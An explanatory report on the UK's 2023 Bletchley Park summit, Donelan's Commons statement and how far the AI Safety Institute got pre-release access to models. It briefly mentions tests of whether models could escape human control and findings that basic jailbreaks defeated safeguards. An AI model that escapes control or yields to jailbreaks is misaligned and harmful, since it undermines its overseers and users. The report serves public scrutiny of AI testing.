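# Michelle Donelan's 2023 Commons statement on the Bletchley Park summit and the voluntary testing of AI models before release

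## What governments and companies agreed at Bletchley Park

The UK government hosted the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society groups attended. They mainly discussed frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. On the second day, a group of governments and AI companies reached an understanding about pre-deployment testing, in which someone outside the company evaluates a model before its release. A week later, Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, described this to the House of Commons in an oral statement as an agreement on government-led testing, and MPs asked what would hold the companies to it. The official accounts from that week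 differ on what the companies had agreed to do.

### Why the government wanted to test models itself

Donelan led the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Rishi Sunak had created as Prime Minister. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who served as Sunak's representative for the summit, gave the fullest explanation of why DSIT wanted outside testing. He gave it on 8 November to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, the cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises DSIT. According to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Clifford used the example of GPT-4, then the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. OpenAI finished building it in the summer of 2022 and spent six months testing it, largely with its own staff and a few contractors. Clifford thought this was responsible but saw two weaknesses. The first was that private companies do not know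 enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them. The second was that OpenAI could spend six months testing only because it had no significant competitor at the time, whereas by late 2023 each month of testing meant lost business.

Clifford expected the models of 2024 to cost between 10 and 100 times as much as GPT-4 and to have capabilities that nobody could predict in detail. Emran Mian, the DSIT director general who gave evidence alongside him, repeated Sunak's public argument that companies should not be "marking their own homework". He also argued that evaluation methods were so immature that there was a strong case for public funding.

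Before the summit, on 12 June, Sunak (2023) announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models "for research and safety purposes". The access was for a new £100 million government team, later called the Frontier AI Taskforce. Sunak did not say how early the access would come or what it would cover. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

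During the summit the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. DSIT set out the Institute's design in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which Donelan presented to Parliament. The Institute would evaluate advanced AI systems, research safety, and pass information between governments, companies and the public. Its first evaluations would examine whether a model could help someone commit a cyberattack or make a weapon, whether it could cause harms to society such as bias, how easily users could defeat its safeguards, and whether it had abilities that might let it escape human control. Mian put the funding at £100 million over two financial years, with the same level to continue until the end of the decade.

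DSIT also wrote that the Institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". All its testing would depend on access to private companies' models. DSIT was more cautious about this access than Sunak had been in June. The three companies had promised access to the Taskforce, and DSIT wrote only that it would "seek" the same for the Institute.

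### Two texts, one of them with companies

The summit's best-known document is the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a statement about risks that twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union agreed on 1 November. The countries affirmed that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, and listed testing tools and public expertise among the things to work on. No company was a party to the Declaration, and it gives governments no access to models. Clifford told the select committee that it was not a treaty and created no formal obligations.

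The understanding about testing came a day later, from a smaller session that Sunak chaired. Its only official record is a chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), and this report calls what it records "the testing agreement" for convenience. On the government side, the statement lists the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the European Union, Australia, Singapore and South Korea, but not China. Clifford denied that there had been any disagreement. He said the organisers had always meant this session for like-minded countries, because Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and Western ones did not serve customers inside it.

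Ten company names follow: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Clifford nevertheless spoke of nine developers. Seven of them were the companies that had given voluntary safety commitments to the White House earlier in 2023, and to these the organisers added the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's company. The numbers agree once Google and Google DeepMind, which belong to the same group, count as one developer. (Some lists from the time reach nine by another route. Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* counts Google twice and leaves out xAI.)

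### The wording of the chair's statement

The governments and companies "have recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together "to collaborate on testing the next generation" of models against national security, safety and societal risks. This mild wording does not commit a company to hand over anything in particular. The rest of the statement is similarly mild. Participants "acknowledged" a set of points and "expressed the shared ambition" to put them into practice, and governments "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in testing.

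The statement divides responsibilities between developers and governments. Developers have the responsibility to "devise and conduct safety testing", meaning tests of their own products. Governments recognise an "increasing role" in ensuring that external evaluation happens, but only for models "developed within their countries". This limit matters for Britain because most of the ten companies are American. Read literally, the statement gives the UK a direct role for Google DeepMind, which is based in London, and leaves OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the United States.

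Britain has other ways to gain access to models, though each is indirect. Governments may work with one another on evaluations "as appropriate". They will also plan to share the results with countries where a company will deploy the model, if they can do so safely, but this doesn't give those countries access to the model itself. The statement also leaves unchanged each government's responsibility to protect its citizens from models used on its territory, which preserves any powers a country already has without adding new ones.

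The strongest wording is that tests of dangerous capabilities "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". All ten companies put their names to this clear endorsement of pre-deployment testing as a norm. But the wording does not specify who should conduct the tests, who must supply the model and to whom, or how long before release they must do so.

In the statement, no named company promises to give the UK a model. The statement sets no deadline for providing access and does not define the "next generation". It also does not specify the form of access, which could range from typing questions into a chat window to holding the model's weights, the learned numbers that allow whoever has them to run and alter the model. A company that declines to cooperate faces no sanction, and no government gains a power to delay or stop a release. The only milestone is for the UK itself,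 which tasked the Institute with having its evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024.

### The stronger official accounts

British ministers and officials described the same session in firmer terms, beginning that day. *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, the UK government's press release of 2 November, called the testing agreement a "ground-breaking plan". In it, Sunak described a "historic agreement" under which governments and companies would test models together before and after release. The body of the release is closer to the chair's statement, saying both sides "recognised" that they have a crucial role in testing. It also quotes the deputy prime minister of Australia, one of the parties. Richard Marles called voluntary commitments good but not "meaningful without more accountability".

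In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak called the testing agreement "landmark" but said it rested on "a series of principles". He also welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models", which is not in the testing statement. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) said it was unclear whether the testing agreement was voluntary or binding, while Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* called it a "legally non-binding deal". LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023) reported that Sunak told the closing press conference that binding requirements would probably be needed at some point, but that this was the time to move quickly without laws.

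The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), a second chair's document of the same date, covers both days of the summit and goes further than the first. It reports that countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release, that companies "agreed that they would support" independent evaluation of their next models, and that the UK "welcomed commitments" from them to work with the Institute on pre-deployment testing. The summary refers readers to the testing statement for details of the plan, but that statement contains no such commitments. The summary also records that several participants thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory basis.

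Paul Scully, the Minister for Tech and the Digital Economy, brought this language into Parliament on 9 November in a written statement, separate from the one Donelan delivered in the chamber that day. Scully's statement, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023), lists among the results "a joint agreement" that frontier models would be tested for safety before and after release. It then repeats the summary's sentences about support and commitments almost word for word. An MP who read only Scully's statement would reasonably have concluded that the companies had promised the Institute their unreleased models.

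Clifford had said as much to the select committee the day before, and under questioning he gave far more detail than any of the written accounts. He said the companies had agreed to work with governments, including national security bodies, on testing for the most extreme risks before releasing the models expected in 2024. When the Labour MP Dawn Butler asked whether developers had agreed to full access, Clifford referred the committee to the statement from day two. He said that in it they had agreed to provide access consistent with such testing. The statement has no sentence to that effect. Clifford was either interpreting it generously or reporting what the companies had said at the meeting.

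Clifford also said that testers should get a model in whatever form the public would get it. They should have a chatbot if the company planned to offer one, the ability to retrain the model on new data if customers could do so, and the full model if the company meant to publish it openly. For this reason the government was "not asking at this stage for full access to the model weights". It did want what Clifford called logging-free access, so that the testers' questions, which might reveal how to build a weapon, would not end up in a later version of the model.

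Clifford said the agreement was "not a law" and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though the government's position was that they had entered into it in good faith. He first spoke of the access agreements "that we have" with companies, but later told Butler that officials were still negotiating contracts with the three labs that had promised access in June, because of the commercial secrets, intellectual property and security questions involved.

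Mian told the committee that the government had "no current plans for legislation". Greg Clark, its chair, pointed out that the King's Speech the day before had set the last legislative programme before an election, so Parliament could not legislate before 2025.

### How much the companies had promised

The companies may well have made a promise. Clifford had worked on the summit for ten weeks and was answering MPs six days after the session, when any of the nine companies could have contradicted him. He also volunteered that the arrangement was weak, which someone overselling it would be unlikely to do. Some testing was already under way. Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct*, published on 5 November 2023, that the Institute's experts had been privately testing frontier models "from labs including Anthropic". A company that was already letting officials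 test its models had little reason to refuse a general assurance that this would continue.

But every account of a firm commitment comes from the British government, which organised the summit and wanted it to succeed. These accounts are not independent of one another, as Scully's borrowing shows. The companies themselves said less. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* collects tributes from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and others. Sam Altman of OpenAI looked forward to "working with the Institute", and Nick Clegg of Meta hoped to help develop benchmarks. None of those quoted offered a model for testing. Anthropic's post discusses the Declaration, the planned scientific report and the Institute, but does not mention a testing agreement.

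Clifford's account is therefore good evidence that British officials left Bletchley Park believing they had a promise. It is much weaker evidence of what any one company thought it had promised, and the only text that all the companies had joined is closer to a statement of principle. A company that later released a model without first showing it to the Institute would have gone against an expectation Sunak had announced publicly, but it would not have broken a published term, because none covered the case. Enforceable terms, if any, would have to come from the access contracts, which were still being negotiated with three of the nine companies on 8 November.

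## Donelan's statement and the questions from MPs

Donelan addressed the Commons on the morning of 9 November 2023, two days after a King's Speech that contained no AI Bill. She began with the Bletchley Declaration and dwelt on China's decision to sign it, then said the government had gone further. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), she announced "an agreement on Government-led testing pre-deployment of the models", which she called "truly a game changer" and said was more than anyone had expected. The new Institute would test the models as a third party.

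She did not say who had made the agreement. She had just been speaking about China, so a listener could easily have assumed that all twenty-eight signatories of the Declaration had joined it. The chair's statement on testing lists only ten countries and the EU. She also did not describe the agreement as voluntary in her statement or her replies.

"Government-led" also goes beyond the chair's statement, which the UK government had published a week earlier. That statement gives governments only a role in ensuring that external evaluations take place, which a government could fulfil by checking that a company had hired an outside laboratory. To lead the testing, a government would have to obtain the model and choose the tests itself. The chair's longer summary of the summit does refer to "state-led testing", but Donelan did not tell MPs that a milder text existed.

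She then turned to legislation. She expected the opposition to demand a "one-size-fits-all 'snapshot in time' piece of legislation", meaning a law written for current technology that would soon be out of date. She said ministers needed to understand the problem better before legislating, rather than rush to produce an inadequate law. In the meantime Britain had its White Paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had published in March 2023. It contains five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, for existing regulators to apply in their own sectors, at first without a new law.

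The government had decided against early legislation seven months before the summit. In her foreword to the White Paper, Donelan explained that rushing to legislate would "risk placing undue burdens on businesses". The testing agreement cannot have been the original reason for that decision, but by November she was using it as one of her main arguments for not changing course.

### Rodda's questions about compulsion

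Labour's Baroness Jones of Whitchurch had already asked in the Lords on 24 October, before the summit, why ministers were not seeking more robust oversight than voluntary guidelines (Hansard, 2023). Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, answered that nobody was advocating unregulated AI and that the White House had secured the voluntary agreement.

Matt Rodda, who replied to Donelan for Labour, welcomed the Institute but said that voluntary commitments created problems. He asked of any new company with advanced capabilities, "how will it be compelled to join the voluntary scheme?" He also asked whether there was a mechanism to stop companies in the scheme from ceasing to cooperate. He pointed out that the King's Speech included a Bill on pedicabs in London but not one on frontier AI. Labour wanted binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models, and one of its ministers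 repeated that promise in office a year later, according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024).

Donelan's long reply covered several of Rodda's other points. He had asked how much computing power the Institute could use, and she listed £900 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and £300 million for research facilities in Cambridge and Bristol, the first of which would open that year. She said it was untrue that Britain had no AI regulation, because multiple regulators were working to the White Paper's principles. She called the testing agreement "monumental" and the start of a process. But she did not say how the government could compel a new company to join or an existing one to stay, nor did she acknowledge that it had no means of doing so. Matt Clifford had told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee the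 day before that companies could walk away, which would have answered the second question.

The existing regulators did not fill this gap. Three months later, in its response to the White Paper consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology conceded that general-purpose systems did not fit neatly "within the remit of any one regulator" and that many regulators could struggle to enforce existing rules against the companies that build them.

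### Other questions about a law

Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the select committee, praised the summit and said it was good to have "access to the frontier models that the summit agreed". He had heard Clifford's evidence the previous day and evidently considered access settled.

Clark then asked about a much narrower law than Rodda's. In the White Paper, DSIT had said it expected to place a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the five principles once parliamentary time allowed, but would drop the idea if monitoring showed that the principles were working without one. Clark wanted Donelan to reconsider and take this last opportunity to legislate before a general election, so that other jurisdictions did not set the rules first. The duty would have applied to regulators, such as those for data protection and competition, and would not have required developers such as OpenAI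 to submit models for testing.

Donelan gave Clark much the same answer as she gave Rodda, that the government should not rush because it needed to understand the risks properly. She also conceded that "we will eventually have to legislate". Her reasoning works better against Rodda's proposal than against Clark's, because the government had already written the principles and could tell regulators to take account of them without knowing more about frontier models.

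Jamie Stone, a Liberal Democrat, partly accepted Donelan's point that a law would take time. He asked for cross-party talks so that policy would survive a change of government, and she agreed to convene a meeting. Stephen Doughty, a Labour MP, said that Britain had often lagged behind, as it had on social media, and asked whether the government was urgently assessing how hostile states were using AI as a weapon. Donelan rejected the comparison, citing the new Online Safety Act, and said that the government was working to tackle misuse at home and internationally. She gave no date for a law, but said that ministers would be "coming back to our White Paper within the year". DSIT's written statement of the same day promised the White Paper response by the end of 2023, but the department published it on 6 February 2024.

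Deidre Brock of the SNP asked why the government had been "caught napping" when the EU was close to finishing its AI Act. Donelan dismissed the idea of a "copycat" of EU law and said that the White Paper's agility had helped to attract leading AI companies to open offices in Britain. This argument differs from the one about time because, if light regulation brings investment, a government has a reason to put off a law however long it has to prepare one.

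### The assurance to Luke Evans

Donelan made her most definite statement of the morning in reply to Luke Evans, a fellow Conservative, who asked how quickly the government would set up the Institute and when the House would see tangible results. She answered that the Institute in effect already existed, as the next stage of the Taskforce, and had begun testing models. She then assured MPs that "there will be pre-deployment testing of the models" due for release within the next six months.

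Unlike the chair's statement, this assurance has a deadline. Six months from 9 November 2023 ended on 9 May 2024, so later events can show whether the testing took place. She did not name the tester, but MPs would naturally have taken her to mean the Institute, because Evans had asked about it and she was describing its work. She also said "the models" without qualification. The ordinary reading is that every important new model from the companies at the summit would be tested before release, although a minister defending the assurance later could argue that testing some of them was enough. She did not say how thorough the tests would be or what would happen if one of them revealed a danger.

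She also could not deliver on this promise alone. No law allowed her to demand a model, and officials were still negotiating access contracts with three of the companies. Her assurance was a prediction that the companies would cooperate, which was what Rodda had asked her about.

### The case for waiting

Across her replies to Rodda and Clark, Donelan argued that the government should secure testing by agreement now and legislate later. Legislation would have to come eventually, but a law would take about a year to pass, and the next models would arrive within six months. The government also did not yet understand the risks well enough to write "long-term fixed solutions" into statute.

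If Donelan's estimates were right, no Bill introduced in November 2023 could have governed models released by May 2024, so a government that wanted to test those models had to ask for access to them. Seeking the agreement was therefore sensible, whatever one's view of legislation. But she told Rodda that ministers "could have waited" and pursued a Bill of their own, as though they had to choose between the two, and the timing does not show that. On her own figures, a Bill introduced that month would have become law around November 2024, in time for the models after the next ones. Each month of delay in starting would push that date back by a month.

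In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies and then, in President Biden's executive order of 30 October, set mandatory reporting requirements for developers of the most powerful systems. The comparison with the UK is imperfect on speed, because a president can issue an order without waiting for Congress to pass a Bill. But the US example does show that a government can ask companies to cooperate voluntarily while also imposing some requirements on them.

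The case against a parallel Bill therefore has to rest on the claim that AI was poorly understood. That claim has some force, because a law on frontier models must define which models it covers, and DSIT later wrote that predicting which systems could pose significant risks "is not straightforward". Rules about what a safe model must or must not do would have been guesswork in 2023, when Donelan's own officials thought evaluation methods were immature. Most of the companies were also American, and a British duty to hand over unreleased models would have been hard to enforce against a company that chose to launch elsewhere first. Donelan did not raise this practical difficulty with MPs.

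But a law could have required developers to notify the Institute of a new model and give it access for a set period, with its staff choosing the tests, without defining what makes a model safe. Uncertainty about the risks is a reason to want that access, because officials would learn what the models can do by testing them. The "snapshot" objection to such a law is even weaker, because Parliament can let ministers update thresholds without a new Act. In February 2024, DSIT suggested a similar approach, with "dynamic thresholds" based on the computing power used to train a model and on its performance in areas of risk.

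The argument that an agreement is quicker than a law also depends on the companies keeping to the agreement, and Donelan did not explain why she expected them to. If she had given Rodda a reason, perhaps that they valued the government's expertise or feared being singled out for refusing, MPs could have judged how long the arrangement was likely to last.

### The select committee hearing in December

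Clark had a better chance to press her on 13 December, when Donelan gave evidence to his committee. The transcript, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), opens with Clark asking whether she expected to introduce an AI Bill during that session of Parliament. She said no, and repeated that a law took about a year and that new models would be out "within the next six months". She had given the Commons the same six-month estimate five weeks earlier, so the expected date for the new models had slipped from early May to mid-June.

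Clark asked how a one-clause Bill requiring regulators to have due regard to the government's own principles could stifle innovation. Donelan replied that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that aspect of AI alone, and that any Bill would surely tackle other issues too, but she did not say that the one-clause Bill would stifle innovation. When Clark inferred that she had a broader law in mind, Donelan said that the government had not decided its contents or timing.

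Her better evidence came from officials in Brussels, who had told her that the EU's AI Office, which would evaluate models under the AI Act, would not be fully functional for two to three years, whereas the Institute could already evaluate models. This supports her claim that passing a law does not by itself produce people who can test a model, but it is not an argument against having both a law and people who can test models. Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative MP, agreed with her, saying that people kept calling for legislation without explaining what it should contain.

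Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour member, asked whether the safety testing announced at the summit had begun. Donelan said that the Institute had evaluated some earlier models but not the next generation, "because they are not ready to be evaluated yet". This clarifies her remark to Evans that testing had begun. The Institute had tested models that were already available, but in mid-December it had not yet tried the new part of the promise, which was to test models before release.

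Graham Stringer, another Labour member, relayed a warning from academics at Harvard that a small number of clever libertarians with little regard for democracy controlled the technology companies. Donelan disagreed, citing the testing agreement as proof. She said the companies had "voluntarily signed up" to allow pre-deployment testing, using a word she had avoided in the Commons. She was treating the absence of compulsion as evidence of good faith. But a company can easily make such a promise and break it without penalty, so its conduct when a launch date is near is better evidence of its intentions.

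Clark was sceptical for another reason. He said that large companies that have made advances tend to block the path for those behind them, and might welcome government attention as a way to do so. Donelan said that she was aware of the risk and was not "pulling up the drawbridge". In the same answer, six weeks after the summit, she listed things that companies still needed to do more of, including "access and transparency to enable us to do evaluations".

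### DSIT's conditions for binding rules

DSIT's response of February 2024 gave the first official account of what might lead the government to legislate. Donelan had said only that a law would come eventually. The response contains several conditions for binding duties on the developers of highly capable general-purpose systems:

- existing measures are no longer adequate, and the government has identified targeted ones that would reduce the risks;
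- it is not sufficiently confident that "all relevant parties" would implement voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks effectively;
- binding rules would reduce risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

The second condition is close to what Rodda had asked about. A single important developer refusing to join, or leaving, would seem to meet it. DSIT also admitted that if more companies began to build highly capable systems, "the governance of voluntary approaches will be much harder", and that commercial incentives might not always match the public good. This answered his point about new companies more frankly than Donelan had in the chamber, but DSIT still offered no way to bring such companies in.

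The list is a weak commitment to act. The government would have to be satisfied on every point, and it would be the sole judge. DSIT set no date for a decision and no measure of adequate compliance, so a company could not tell what conduct would make a law more likely. The duties DSIT had in mind for such a law included risk management, corporate governance and transparency about training data. It did not list a duty to give the Institute a model before release, and wrote only of an "emerging consensus on the need to explore" pre-deployment testing. A law on these lines might therefore have left the testing agreement voluntary.

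DSIT was no more consistent about what the companies had promised than ministers had been in November. In the summary of its response, it wrote that leading developers had "committed to sharing the most powerful AI models with governments for testing". Further on, it wrote that governments and companies had agreed that both had "a crucial role to play", and that leading companies had separately pledged "priority access" to the Institute. The commitment described in the summary would be substantial, but the chair's statement supports something closer to the later account.

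The smaller Bill became even less likely. Most respondents to the consultation's question on a duty for regulators agreed that it would clarify and strengthen regulators' mandates, though nearly a quarter said that regulators would need more resources to carry it out. DSIT still anticipated introducing the duty after a trial period, but would first "evaluate whether it is necessary and effective". It asked key regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024 and promised an update on duties for developers by the end of that year. WiredGov reported that Clark welcomed the further details.

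On the day DSIT published the response, Donelan appeared before the Lords Communications and Digital Committee. *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024), the committee's transcript of the hearing, records that she again warned against "lurching towards legislation" that would be out of date before it took effect. Baroness Harding asked what progress the Institute had made in assessing risks. Donelan said it was "already testing the models", but the government would not give a running commentary on which ones because some of the information was commercially sensitive. She promised Parliament a general update that Friday.

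Commercial secrecy is a reasonable ground for not naming an unreleased product, but it becomes harder to defend once the product is on sale. It is also difficult to reconcile with DSIT's second condition, which depends on whether companies are keeping their word. Without a public list of the models the Institute had tested and when it tested them, MPs could not judge that for themselves. They could check the assurance Donelan had given Evans only against what the Institute and the companies chose to disclose.

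## Whether the Institute got access to new models in 2024

The AI Safety Institute began pre-deployment testing sometime in the eight weeks before 5 February 2024. In mid-December 2023, Donelan had told the select committee that the next generation of models was not ready to evaluate. On 5 February, the Institute wrote in its third progress report that it had "begun pre-deployment testing for potentially harmful capabilities on advanced AI systems". It had 23 technical researchers by then and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year.

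### The developers' questions about the tests

In the same week, the Financial Times reported that developers had become impatient with the testing. In *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*, a China Daily article, Gale (2024) writes that the Financial Times's unnamed sources said the companies wanted the Institute to work faster. The companies also wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the Institute found a fault. People close to the companies pointed out that no law required them to change a product or delay its release because of a test.

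The chair's statement from Bletchley Park left both questions open, and they became pressing once the Institute had models to test and developers had launch dates to meet. The complaint is also some evidence that the Institute got access, since a company that had refused to take part would have had little reason to ask how long the tests would last. But it does not show whether the models were still unreleased.

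Ian Hogarth, who chaired the Institute, replied on LinkedIn that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". His claim is firmer than the summit chair's statement, in which the companies accepted that someone should test models before release but did not say who. A government spokesperson told the Financial Times that testing was under way and that the government welcomed "ongoing access" to the most capable models. If the Institute found risks, the government would expect developers to take "any relevant action ahead of launching". This did not tell the companies how long a test would last. MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models* reported that Google DeepMind confirmed it was working with the Institute, while OpenAI and Meta declined to comment.

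On 6 February, Donelan gave the Lords Communications and Digital Committee a similar account of the purpose of testing. She said the Institute would identify risks "so that the developers can fix them", and she counted this as a way of reducing the danger. Testing reduces the danger only if developers act on the findings, and the Institute had no power to make them do so.

The Institute was also short of staff. The Guardian's *Marc Warner, CEO of London-based Faculty AI, sees new body as an international standard setter* reported an acknowledgement that the Institute could not test "all released models" and would focus on the most advanced. Warner warned of a backlog if the government ended up "red teaming everything", meaning attacking every model to find its weaknesses. The Institute said in its approach to evaluations, published on 9 February, that pre-deployment testing would concentrate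 on the areas where it could add most value. It chose models by how accessible they were expected to be and how likely they were to have harmful capabilities, which it estimated from the computing power used to train them. This was a sensible way to ration a small team, but it means that a model could have gone untested because the Institute never asked for it, rather than because its developer refused.

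### What ministers and the Institute reported that spring

In November 2023 Greg Clark, the select committee's chair, had described access to the models as something the summit had agreed. Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024) records that on 17 April he told Donelan that developers were about to release more sophisticated models, and asked her to confirm that the Institute had had access to them. He also asked whether developers had changed their models when the Institute requested it.

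Donelan said the Institute was the first in the world to test models both before and after release. She would not say which models, because the information was "highly commercially sensitive". She said the government expected "relevant action" where the Institute found risks, and that it was committed to holding developers to account. She did not say how it would do so or whether any developer had made a change. Her answer is evidence that some pre-release testing was taking place, but not that it covered the models Clark had in mind.

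Earlier that month the British and American institutes had agreed to work together. Donelan's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* lists joint testing and shared access to models among the terms. Britain had good reason to want this, because most developers were American. But the only joint exercise they specifically promised was on a model the public could already use.

The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) came out on 20 May, eleven days after the end of the six months in which Donelan had promised pre-deployment testing. In it, Hogarth gave the Institute's first indication of how many models it had tested before release, writing that "we ran our tests on a frontier model before it was deployed". He added that the Chancellor had already announced this in the Budget. The Budget was in March, so the test fell within the six months. Hogarth did not name the model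 or its developer and gave no results. He wrote that leading companies had shown "real engagement" with pre-deployment testing and that the Institute would share more in due course. He also described the Bletchley Park deal more mildly than he had in February, as an agreement by countries and companies "to collaborate on safety evaluations".

The results the Institute published that day came from models already available to the public. Its staff had tested them in April for their usefulness in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, their ability to act autonomously, and the strength of their safeguards. Even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, worked on them. Such findings are useful after a model's release, but pre-deployment testing was supposed to give them to developers beforehand.

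Three days later Saqib Bhatti, a junior DSIT minister, reported to the Commons on a second AI summit, held that week in Seoul. According to Hansard's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), he said the Institute had "conducted its first pre-deployment testing" on advanced AI systems. He described what leaders and companies had accepted at Bletchley Park as a "principle" that governments should play some part in testing. This is much closer to the chair's statement than to the "Government-led testing" that Donelan had announced to MPs six months before.

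Chris Bryant, replying for Labour, asked whether the companies at Bletchley Park had shared their models with the Institute before deploying them, "as the Prime Minister pledged they would", and whether the voluntary agreements were "just empty words". Bhatti accepted that the agreements were voluntary and talked about AI in the health service, election security and investment, but he did not answer the question about access.

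Commercial secrecy is a weaker excuse for Bhatti than it was for Donelan in April. Bryant had not asked him to name a model, and if every company had cooperated, Bhatti could have said so without revealing anything about an unreleased product. His silence does not prove that a company had held back, because Bryant had asked more than a dozen questions and ministers often skip some, but he did pass up a chance to claim a success for the government.

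The new promises made in Seoul also left open whether the Institute would get access to new models. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. According to Bhatti, they would take input on those thresholds from "trusted actors, including home Governments, as appropriate". A company could take such input without letting a government test its models.

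### The select committee's request for names

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its final report on AI governance on 28 May. The committee wrote that it was "concerned by suggestions" that the Institute had been unable to test unreleased models, and that this would undermine the Institute's mission "if true". It did not find that developers had refused the Institute access. It relied on an article that Politico had published in April, and cited no evidence from the Institute or a developer. It also noted that Donelan had not told the Commons which models the Institute would test before release, and that the government had still not confirmed this when the committee finished its report.

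The committee was right to be cautious. A minister who will not say which models officials have tested may be hiding a refusal or simply keeping a confidence, and MPs had no means of telling which. The committee therefore asked the government to publish:

- the models that the Institute had tested before release, with the nature of the tests and a summary of the findings;
- any changes that developers had made as a result, and any that they had declined to make;
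- the models that the Institute had been unable to access, and why;
- the name of any developer that had refused access, and its justification.

The committee wrote that a refusal would contravene "the reported agreement" at Bletchley Park. The word "reported" is more cautious than Clark's wording in November. The information would also have let MPs judge whether DSIT's condition about confidence in voluntary measures had been met.

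After a general election in July, the new Labour government replied on 10 January 2025. Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that the government said the Institute was working with multiple developers, but that many of the details were commercially sensitive and could not be published. Another summary titled *Governance of AI*, by the law firm Wiggin, adds that work was continuing on access agreements with frontier developers for testing before and after release. Neither summary mentions a list of models or names a developer. Both say the government promised to put the Institute on a statutory footing.

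Fourteen months after Matt Clifford told the committee about the contract talks, the government was still trying to secure agreements with at least some developers. This shows that the Bletchley Park summit had not settled the terms of access, though it does not prove that the original talks had failed, since the government may have been seeking better terms or adding new companies.

Apart from commercial secrecy, the government had a practical reason for discretion, because the Institute depended on the goodwill of the companies it might have to name. Publicity was the only sanction available against a developer that refused access, and using it could have led that developer to withdraw whatever access the Institute still had.

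### Tests in the second half of 2024

The evidence of access improves towards the end of the year. In the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from October 2024, staff wrote that they had conducted "several pre-deployment tests". They also explained how long testing takes, which developers had wanted to know in February. The Institute was piloting three levels of testing:

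| Level | What testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Run automated questions and tasks across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Work by hand to draw out more of the model's abilities, with some attacks by experts | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert attacks, and sometimes trials comparing people who use the model with people who use existing tools such as internet search | Several weeks |

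Staff would move to a higher level of testing only if the quicker tests produced surprising or worrying results. A developer whose model produced no such results could therefore expect to wait about two weeks, though the Institute described the scheme as a work in progress, so this was an aim rather than a guarantee. Even several weeks is short compared with the six months OpenAI had spent testing GPT-4, and outside testing on this scale could supplement a company's own testing but not replace it.

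The Institute acknowledged that the science of such tests was too young for an outside evaluator to certify a model as safe, and said that nobody should draw strong conclusions from automated tests alone. It said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to find everything a determined user might get a model to do. It also named tight timelines as a key challenge, "particularly pre-deployment", which means a model could pass and still have a dangerous ability that the testers had not had time to find.

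In November officials said the Institute had tested 16 models in its first year. Hersey (2024), in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, reported that one of them was OpenAI's. Officials said companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because the Institute was "world leading". The officials wanted to work with more companies and thought a law would make this easier, which suggests that some developers they wanted to reach were not yet taking part.

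The best evidence of access is that the AI Security Institute lists pre-deployment evaluations of two named models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which it carried out jointly with its American counterpart. These entries are more informative than any total of models tested, because they identify the model and record that the testing came before release. They also show that two American companies gave a British body access that the chair's statement, read literally, did not call for. But Anthropic released its model in October 2024 and OpenAI released o1 in December, so neither test helps to show what happened in the six months Donelan had spoken about.

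### Why the totals settle so little

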